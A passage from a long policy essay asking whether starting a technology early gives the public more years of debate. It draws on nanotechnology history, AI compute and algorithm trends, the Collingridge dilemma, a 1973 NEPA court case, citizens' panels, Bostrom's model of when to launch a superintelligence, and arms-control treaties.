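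Other cases fit less well. Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up, but the cause was internal, since the next design needed three changes at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, so there is no sign that alcohol suddenly became cheaper. The cost of nuclear power fell in the 1960s and then rose as regulation increased. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could make plants ten times cheaper, which would return costs to about where they were. If the earlier fall in costs had continued unseen, plants should become about a million times cheaper. The interwar US navy was suggested as a possible partial case in the discussion of Heninger's review, but the size of navies depends mainly on the international situation.

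These results count against the basic model, in which a project that waits twenty years takes less than half as long. People who want to slow AI down and use the review to argue that a pause is safe are claiming that idle years do little to speed up later work. They must also accept that a late start would not shorten the debate much, and that an early start would make the technology arrive sooner by almost the full length of the head start.

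The evidence is limited, though. Few technologies have stopped for a clear outside reason, and many of the graphs had no steady trend to return to. Two of Heninger's explanations also apply only to bans. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and a ban drives away investors and students who may not come back. Neither effect would slow a technology that people had left alone without banning it.

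His third explanation bears directly on the technology base. If the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, progress in the input slows too. Racing cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. This suggests that Drexler's premise should hold best when other people want a project's tools for other reasons, and poorly when nobody else would buy them.

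### Molecular manufacturing after 1986

Molecular manufacturing comes close to showing what happens when nobody starts developing a technology, and it needs both kinds of tool. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, Snodin guessed that the technology had come about 10% of the way in 35 years, and described very uneven progress. Protein engineering, which has many uses in medicine, had advanced a great deal, helped by better computing. But the manipulation of single atoms with scanning probe microscopes had not improved very much since IBM first demonstrated it in 1989. Using protein structures to position molecules and join them together may be the first step on one of Drexler's routes to an assembler, but nobody had done it yet.

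Snodin also saw few commercial uses for the first steps towards the technology, even if later stages would have many. That explains why some of the tools it needs improved without a dedicated project and others did not. A team starting today would have far better software than one starting in 1990, but would still have to invent much of its own equipment. If that equipment takes ten years to develop whenever the project begins, the whole project will take at least ten years, however much computers improve.

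His guesses allow a rough estimate of how fast the pace has been improving. He put the median date of arrival at 2110, if the technology is possible. If the field did a tenth of the work between 1987 and 2022 and is to finish in 2110, its pace would have to double about every 36 years, or improve by 1.9% a year. That equals the slowest rate in the patent estimates, so on these figures Drexler's argument is weakest for the technology he had in mind.

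Both guesses are very rough, and the median allows for the chance that AI will greatly speed up the work. A determined project might have gone much faster. He noted that few people had tried to build the technology directly, so there was little evidence about how quickly they could do it.

Robin Hanson had made a similar guess nine years earlier in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He estimated that the field had come 10–30% of the way to full nanotechnology since Drexler's first book, "with no noticeable acceleration", and concluded that one to three centuries remained. Hanson admired Drexler's engineering and agreed that physics allows such machines, but objected that Drexler gave no good reason to expect them to arrive suddenly. Drexler had described what a mature technology could do quickly, which is little evidence of how quickly people will develop it. Hanson observed that jet aircraft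 can circle the world in a day or two, but that this hardly meant the first country with any industry could conquer the world.

If Hanson is right, the case for starting early to allow debate is weaker for two reasons. If progress is steady, later work goes no faster than early work, so a late start doesn't shorten the time for debate. And if nothing sudden happens at the end of development, the public has less need for an early start, because it could wait for the first working assembler and still have decades to debate before the technology had dramatic effects.

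He may have been wrong to expect a steady pace. Over 27 years, a pace that increases by 2% a year is hard to tell from a constant one, especially when nobody can measure progress to within a factor of three. A reader replied that one or two centuries seemed right if human minds did all the work, but an acceleration would be perfectly reasonable if advanced machine intelligence took over much of it.

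### Chips and algorithms in AI

There is better data on this question for AI than for nanotechnology. AI's technology base has two main parts, computer chips and algorithms. "Algorithms" here means everything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less computing, including better selection of training data as well as better program designs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in software this way. Chips improve partly because people want them for games, phones and science, while algorithms for training AI improve mainly because AI developers work on them.

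To measure the two separately, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on the computing *F* used to train it and the quality *b* of its algorithms:

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's open Llama models, because the models within each family share the same training method and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

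The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Algorithms account for about 0.3 of this and larger training runs for the remaining 0.25. Most of the growth in training runs came from spending more money. If the price of computing falls at the rate Belrose gives, cheaper chips add less than 0.05 units a year, or about 8% of the total. So the part of AI's base that might grow without AI developers seems small.

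The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families run from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a rough guess of 4.5-fold a year.

Chips and algorithms are also hard to separate, because some algorithms are useful only with a lot of computing. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. By extrapolation, it was an estimated 91 times as efficient at the scale on which researchers introduced it in 2017. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*,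 adds that some innovations make results worse at small scale. A team with the computers of 1995 could have tried some of today's best ideas and reasonably rejected them.

Some of what counts as algorithmic progress also came from outside the field. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and the public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 dataset contained only web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, whereas later ones drew on the whole web. The people who wrote those pages were not trying to build AI, so this part of the base grew whether or not anyone had started developing it. But choosing the useful pages took AI research. Patel and Han also think that data matters less for large models,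 and that better methods were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use much more computing power.

AI's first decades therefore fit Drexler's second and third premises well. An early developer lacked the chips, the training text and any way to recognise the best algorithms, and could not have produced most of these alone.

### How AI developers speed up their own work

Progress can speed up once the technology works well enough to attract money and to help with its own development. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their data and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it. The increase is slightly less than the doubling they had set as their threshold, and their method gave a false alarm 38% of the time in tests on artificial data.

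Later evidence supports this. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had independently found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the finding properly. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves.

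Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that 80% of the speed-up came from AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that counting this reduces AI's share to less than half. Either way, the speed-up came from something developers did. The feedback model broadly fits this period, because the tools improve faster when people use them to build AI.

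Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous few years. Progress in capability has not sped up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about what the difference means.

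Anthropic's figures show how much developers can improve their models through better methods. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the prediction errors of the company's models after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same error, but their scores on the company's index of capability rose from 130 to 140, as Radar Digital reports. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

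Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. But he also thinks computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

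### What would pile up during a pause

If developers produce most of the technology base themselves, most of it stops growing when they stop. The size of any overhang then depends on which activities a pause leaves alone. The estimates of Ho and colleagues give a rough idea for a pause of five years:

| What continues during the pause | Jump in capability when it ends | Equivalent in normal progress |
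|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 0.2 units | 5 months |
| Cheaper chips and growing spending on them | 1.3 units | 2.3 years |
| Chips, spending and research on algorithms | 2.75 units | 5 years |

If only chips improve during a pause, each year of the pause adds about one month of normal progress to the jump that follows. That jump is much smaller than the sudden return to trend that opponents of a pause fear. They would be right about a ban that stopped companies from training stronger models but let them keep buying chips and improving their methods. Even the smaller jump might not happen immediately.

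The same reasoning weakens Altman's case for building AGI early, while computing is scarce, because developers' work makes computing less scarce over time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a training run that would need every available chip today would need only 1/36 of those chips two years later. Hurrying leaves less time for chips to accumulate, but it also produces more efficient algorithms sooner.

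Part of the overhang argument still holds, because cheaper chips speed up research as well as training. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. Five years of cheaper chips would let the same budget buy four times as much computing, so the same number of researchers would work 4^0.45, or nearly 1.9, times as fast. At this rate, their pace would double about every five and a half years, which is close to the doubling time in the basic model. Part of Drexler's premise therefore holds for AI, since a team that starts later does work faster, as long as chips keep improving without it and new ideas don't become much harder to find.

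The argument is weakest in assuming that chips would keep improving. Heninger points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's specialised AI chips, so stopping AI would remove much of the reason to improve them. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that computing might be AI's real bottleneck, and that it would keep getting cheaper despite a pause. Computing is more likely to keep getting cheaper if the pause covers only the most advanced new models, because companies would still want better chips to run the models they already sell. That is less likely if nobody starts building AI at all, because chipmakers would never have had those customers.

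## Is an early year of debate worth as much as a late one?

Drexler's conclusion is based on the number of years of debate, which gives every year equal weight. In the basic model, starting in year 0 instead of year 20 gives the public 18.5 more years of debate, but most of them come when developers have built very little. One year of debate about a machine that exists may achieve more than ten years about one that nobody can describe. But once the machine exists, its owners may have too much at stake to listen to the public.

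### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. In the early years they can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily.

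*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why people know little about a technology's effects early on. The technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and come to depend on it. When a British royal commission reported on the motor car in 1906, one of the main complaints was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Hardly anyone was worrying about smog, though Parliament could still have changed almost anything about motoring.

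The basic model can show how much this matters. Let *f* be the share of the work that developers have done. Suppose that knowledge of the technology is proportional to *f* and freedom to change course is proportional to 1 − *f*. If a useful debate needs both, a year of debate is worth 4*f*(1 − *f*). (The 4 makes a year worth at most 1, when half the work is done.) The table gives the total value for each project, along with the totals if only knowledge or only freedom matters.

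| What makes a year of debate valuable | Start in year 0 | Start in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all years count equally | 30.0 | 11.5 |
| Freedom to change course | 23.3 | 7.2 |
| Knowledge of the technology | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Both | 12.9 | 7.1 |

If debate needs both, the early start is still better, but by about six good years instead of 18.5, because the early project's first fifteen years are worth only about two good years in total. If only knowledge matters, the early start gains less than two and a half years. Drexler's advantage stays nearly as large only if people can argue well about a technology they hardly understand.

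Collingridge thought people should accept their ignorance and make decisions they can reverse or correct later, rather than try to forecast better. He blamed the inflexibility of mature technologies on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. A country that wants to keep its options open might therefore prefer many small power stations to a few enormous ones, even at a higher price. For Drexler's argument, this means a slow early project helps most if it stays small and keeps developing several designs.

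Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge far more often than they engage with his ideas. One result is that people often take the dilemma as a case for acting early. According to the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer objects that the dilemma merely restates the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law, and implies that governments should control technologies while they are young. This criticism is fair to some people who cite Collingridge but less fair to Collingridge himself, who wanted to preserve control over mature technologies because he doubted that anyone could foresee enough to act well at the beginning.

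The dilemma is also only a tendency. Governments removed lead from petrol and phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, although whole industries depended on both. But the harm was gradual enough for governments to act decades after the products came into use. A runaway replicator or an uncontrollable AI might not leave time for such a late correction.

### When a court had to choose the moment

American judges faced the same problem in a case about nuclear power. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of their major actions. The Atomic Energy Commission was then developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973) reports that Congress had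 recently been providing about $100 million a year for the program. The commission expected breeders to supply a quarter of the country's electricity by 2000. It also expected that they would by then have produced 600,000 cubic feet of waste that would stay dangerous for hundreds of years.

The Scientists' Institute for Public Information, a group that collected and published information on social issues, sued for a statement on the whole programme. The commission was willing to write one for each plant. It conceded that it would eventually have to write one for the programme too, but argued that doing so this early would mean looking "into the crystal ball", according to *NEPA Evaluation of Technological Research and Development Programs*. A district court ruled for the commission in 1972 because the programme was still at the research stage.

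The D.C. Circuit appeals court reversed this on 12 June 1973 in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. It accepted that a statement written too early would contain little but guesses, but said that one written once the technology was ready would come too late to affect the decision, however accurate it was. The court therefore told agencies to balance four considerations. The table gives its findings on the breeder and, for comparison, how Drexler's assemblers might have fared in 1990.

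| Consideration | Breeder reactor, 1973 | Assemblers, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is commercial success, and how soon? | Likely, with a workable design planned for 1980 | Disputed, and probably decades away |
| How much do people know about the effects and the alternatives? | A good deal, much of it from the commission's own studies | Very little |
| How far is the programme committing resources and closing off options? | Far, since it was drawing money away from other energy research | Hardly at all, since no programme existed |
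| How severe could the effects be? | Severe | Possibly catastrophic |

All four considerations favoured an immediate statement on the breeder. Only the last, the size of the danger, would have favoured one on assemblers, and the court did not say whether a large enough danger could outweigh the other three.

The part of the court's reasoning that matters most for Drexler is that once technologies are commercially feasible, "the investment in their development acts to compel their application". In the basic model, the team spends evenly but gets most of its results at the end. A team that starts in year 0 has spent 84% of its money by the time it has done half the work, compared with 68% for a team that starts in year 20. If vested interests grow with spending, a slow early project gives them more time to form before the public has many results to judge.

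The judges also had a practical answer to the dilemma. The commission could make its first statement general and amend it as it learned more. They said agencies with long research programmes should check regularly, perhaps every year, whether the time for a statement had come, and give their reasons if they decided it had not. That way, agencies would not have to pick the right date in advance.

Even so, the commission was wrong to expect utilities to build 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s and 453 in the 1990s. Congress ended funding for the demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee, in 1983, and American utilities never built a commercial fleet. The programme statement may have helped critics by giving them official figures to dispute, but rising costs, slower growth in electricity demand and fear that plutonium would spread probably did more to end the project.

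The Supreme Court later let agencies wait longer before writing an environmental impact statement. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) it rejected a similar balancing test and held that an agency owes a statement only once it makes an actual proposal. In *Andrus v. Sierra Club* (1979) it held that a request for funding is not a proposal for legislation and so does not require a statement. These rules are easier to apply, but they allow a research programme to run for years before anyone has to write down where it might lead.

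### Drexler's own caution

The 1991 afterword to *Unbounding the Future* puts off lobbying and new regulation, but in the Foresight Institute's text it also calls planning for nanotechnology "overdue", because a well-prepared world would take years to bring about. *Unbounding the Future* expects the decisive moments to come later, and says that a few thousand people ready to write to Congress "in some crucial year" could prevent a disastrous, short-sighted law. On this view, the early years are for training people to win that later debate.

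By 2014 Drexler was even more cautious. Beckstead (2014), in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, summarised Drexler's view that significant efforts to promote policy research would be premature until there were more credible and widely accepted assessments of whether the technology was feasible. Until then, he thought, such research would have little immediate effect. He suggested that a donor should instead pay for meetings to assess the technology's feasibility and plan its development.

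His position had softened slightly by the following January. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he thought it would be good to start the policy conversation relatively early, but found it hard to imagine the ideas gaining political support before people understood the technology and believed in it. As in 1991, he worried that too much talk of arms control would give people the wrong picture of the technology, so he wanted experts in energy, climate, farming and medicine to join the conversation from the beginning.

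This advice leaves little time. In the 2014 conversation, Drexler said it would be hard to rule out success within ten years of setting up a well-funded and well-organised programme. The acceptance that would make policy research worthwhile would also attract funding for such a programme. If policy researchers wait for that acceptance, they may have only ten years, and Drexler estimated in 2001 that their work could take decades.

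Waiting for acceptance also lets sceptics block the debate. According to Beckstead's notes, Drexler said that leaders of the nanotechnology community in Washington had pressed the National Academies first not to study feasibility and then to reach a negative conclusion. The reviewers recommended more research, but this recommendation was left out of the summary of their report and attracted little attention.

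### What early debate about nanotechnology achieved

Governments nevertheless paid for organised public debate about nanotechnology while the field was young. *Responsible research and innovation* links the dilemma of control to policymakers' growing willingness to rethink how society directs science, including the public's part in it. The 2003 US nanotechnology law called for regular public discussions and named citizens' panels as one way to hold them.

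In 2005 a panel of about twenty people in Halifax, England, questioned experts over several weeks. The organisers included Greenpeace, the *Guardian* and a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Among other things, the panel asked for plain labels on products containing manufactured nanoparticles. In 2008, 74 Americans in six places spent a month considering how nanotechnology and related fields might enhance human abilities. They wanted better regulation and more public information, and cared more about treating disease than about enhancing healthy people.

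These panels showed that people with no scientific training could learn about an unfamiliar subject and make sensible recommendations in a few weeks. This is encouraging for supporters of early debate, but it also weakens the case for a very long one. If a panel can reach an informed view that quickly, the slow part must be something else, such as persuading the other 300 million people or getting a government to act.

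Learning about a technology may also divide people. In 2009 the law professor Dan Kahan and four colleagues published an experiment with more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Some read a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits before giving their opinion of them, and the others read nothing. People with different cultural values held similar opinions if they had read nothing. Among those who read the account, people who valued individual enterprise and respect for authority tended to see more benefit, while people who valued equality and community tended to see more risk.

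The researchers also explained why earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better. People who already tended to like new technology were more likely to have read about nanotechnology. So the surveys gave no reason to expect that other people would like it more if they learned about it.

If people take sides as soon as they hear of a technology, the extra years that Drexler wanted might only harden their positions. But participants in the experiment read for just a few minutes and couldn't ask questions or talk to anyone who disagreed. Panels that met for weeks agreed on recommendations. And nanotechnology never became a partisan issue in the United States, perhaps because so many people had still heard nothing about it in 2008.

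It is hard to find decisions that the panels changed. In the clearest case, a British research council held public workshops in 2008 before deciding which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. Participants favoured preventing disease and diagnosing it early, and were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat patients automatically. The council took this into account in its call for proposals. It could do so easily because the workshops came just before a decision it had to make anyway.

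Governments did adopt some rules, but most have explanations other than the panels. In 2006 the city of Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to report the nanoparticles they made or used. Since 2013 the European Union has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials in ingredient lists, which resembles what the Halifax panel wanted. But consumer groups and members of the European Parliament had also been asking for labels, and nobody has shown that the panels had any effect.

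These discussions did little to prepare anyone for assemblers, because they dealt with materials already on the market or with enhancement in general. They are therefore better evidence about early debate on products than about the kind of debate Drexler had in mind.

### Bostrom on when to launch a superintelligence

The British workshops were useful because a decision was close. A similar argument about AI is that time is worth most just before the technology arrives, because researchers can then study a real system. The fullest version is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something without it.

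His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence works as intended, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching at once is then better than never launching if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

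Waiting can be better than either choice if safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* the rate at which research lowers it. Let *m*₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The average number of years people have left is greatest after a wait of

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

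If this is negative, they should not wait at all. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. With a 50% risk, it is a little over nine years. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting gains too little, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If it falls by 90% a year, most of the risk is gone after 1.7 years. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and falls neither very quickly nor very slowly.

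#### The value of having the real system

Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI does not yet exist, and researchers have to work with weaker systems and theory. In the second, it exists but its owners have not yet put it into general use. Researchers can now test the actual system and use its abilities to speed up their work, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". In his examples, the risk falls at these rates:

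- 5% or 10% a year before AGI exists
- 70% a year for the first 0.3 years afterwards
- 25% a year for the next year
- 5% or 10% a year for five more years
- 2% a year from then on

By these numbers, the first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by almost half. Without it, the risk falls by 5% a year, so the same reduction would take more than twelve years. The first 3.6 months with the system reduce the risk as much as seven years of earlier work.

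The next table gives results for a case in which AGI is due in ten years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. In this case, people also care 3% less about each successive year, and additional years matter somewhat less to someone who already has many.

| Risk if launched today | Best pause if AGI's date is fixed | Best launch date if developers can also hurry |
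|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 months | 9.7 years early |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 8.7 years early |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 8.7 years early |
| 80% | 1.3 years | 2.8 years early |
| 95% | 1.3 years | On the original date |
| 99% | 1.3 years | 8.6 months late |

In Bostrom's paper, the best plan at a risk of 50% is to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper as saying that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but is risky.

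Bostrom chose these rates of progress as examples rather than measuring them, so the conclusion that time is worth most once AGI exists follows largely from what he assumed. The assumption is reasonable for technical safety research, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from a description of one. It is much less clear for law and politics, because legislators can decide who should own an AGI or answer for its mistakes without examining it. In his example, safety improves 23 times faster in those first months than before, but having an AGI available will not make a parliament 23 times as productive.

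Another version of the model adds safety tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly increases the risk. Bostrom concludes that people should look for a good policy instead of a single best date, much as the judges in the breeder case preferred an annual review to a deadline. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

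#### Objections to the model

Most critics objected to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that the model ignores future generations and assumes that people want only long and pleasant lives. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

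If Haggstrom is right about consent, a late pause is far too short. Developers would have about a year to explain the decision to several billion people and find out what they want, while the finished system sat unused. People could start considering much earlier whether they would ever accept such a risk, because the answer depends more on their values than on the system's design.

In the discussion published with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the moral view behind this reasoning as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He also thought that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The critic replied that governments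 plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent to human extinction.

The best launch date depends heavily on the moral view of whoever chooses it. Suppose someone cares only about humanity's chance of survival, and the world without superintelligence faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. That person should wait until the risk at launch falls to 0.001 / (0.001 + *r*). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's simplest model. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), studied the same trade-off for humanity as a whole. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

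The pause may also be impossible to arrange. Bostrom thinks the safest way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. A longer pause would need the rivals or their governments to agree. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

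Bostrom also warns that a pause can come too early. If nothing bad happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be useful. This is a good reason to save a pause for the end, but not to delay discussing one, because an agreement with inspectors would be very hard to write from scratch in the few months when both countries could see how much they stood to gain by breaking it.

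### What takes decades to build

The best argument for early debate is that institutions are slow to build. People may learn more in a late year, but they can act on what they learn only if institutions able to act already exist. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear explosion. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. Governments began discussing a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1950s but finished the text of a treaty only in 1996, after about 2,000 tests, and it has still not come into force.

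Agreement was easier where nobody had much to give up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or claiming territory on the Moon. Countries signed it less than ten years after the first satellite launch, before any of them had done either. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army relied on them.

The court in the breeder case explained this pattern by saying that investment creates pressure to use a technology. Investment in AI is already large enough to create that pressure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. In 2010, when DeepMind was new, a treaty on superintelligence would have threatened far fewer people's money.

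Early agreements, though, may be easy to reach only because they require very little of those who sign them. In 1899, debate at a conference in The Hague produced a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, by which time aircraft looked more useful, and in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya.

Years of debate may have little value unless there are enough of them to set up an institution. Phoenix's organisation thought that an international body for molecular manufacturing might take 20 years to set up. In the basic model, a late start leaves 11.5 years, which is too few however well informed people are, while an early start leaves 30. But if people begin to argue only when developers have done a tenth of the work, even an early start leaves less than 16 years. Somebody would then have to begin designing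 the body before the public showed any interest, as the organisers of the Foresight Institute hoped to do.

Early planners also need to avoid fixing details they cannot yet know. They can decide who may inspect a laboratory, or what its owners must report, without knowing how an assembler or an AGI will work, and leave the technical limits until there is something to measure. They can also require their successors to review the agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether it should continue, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.
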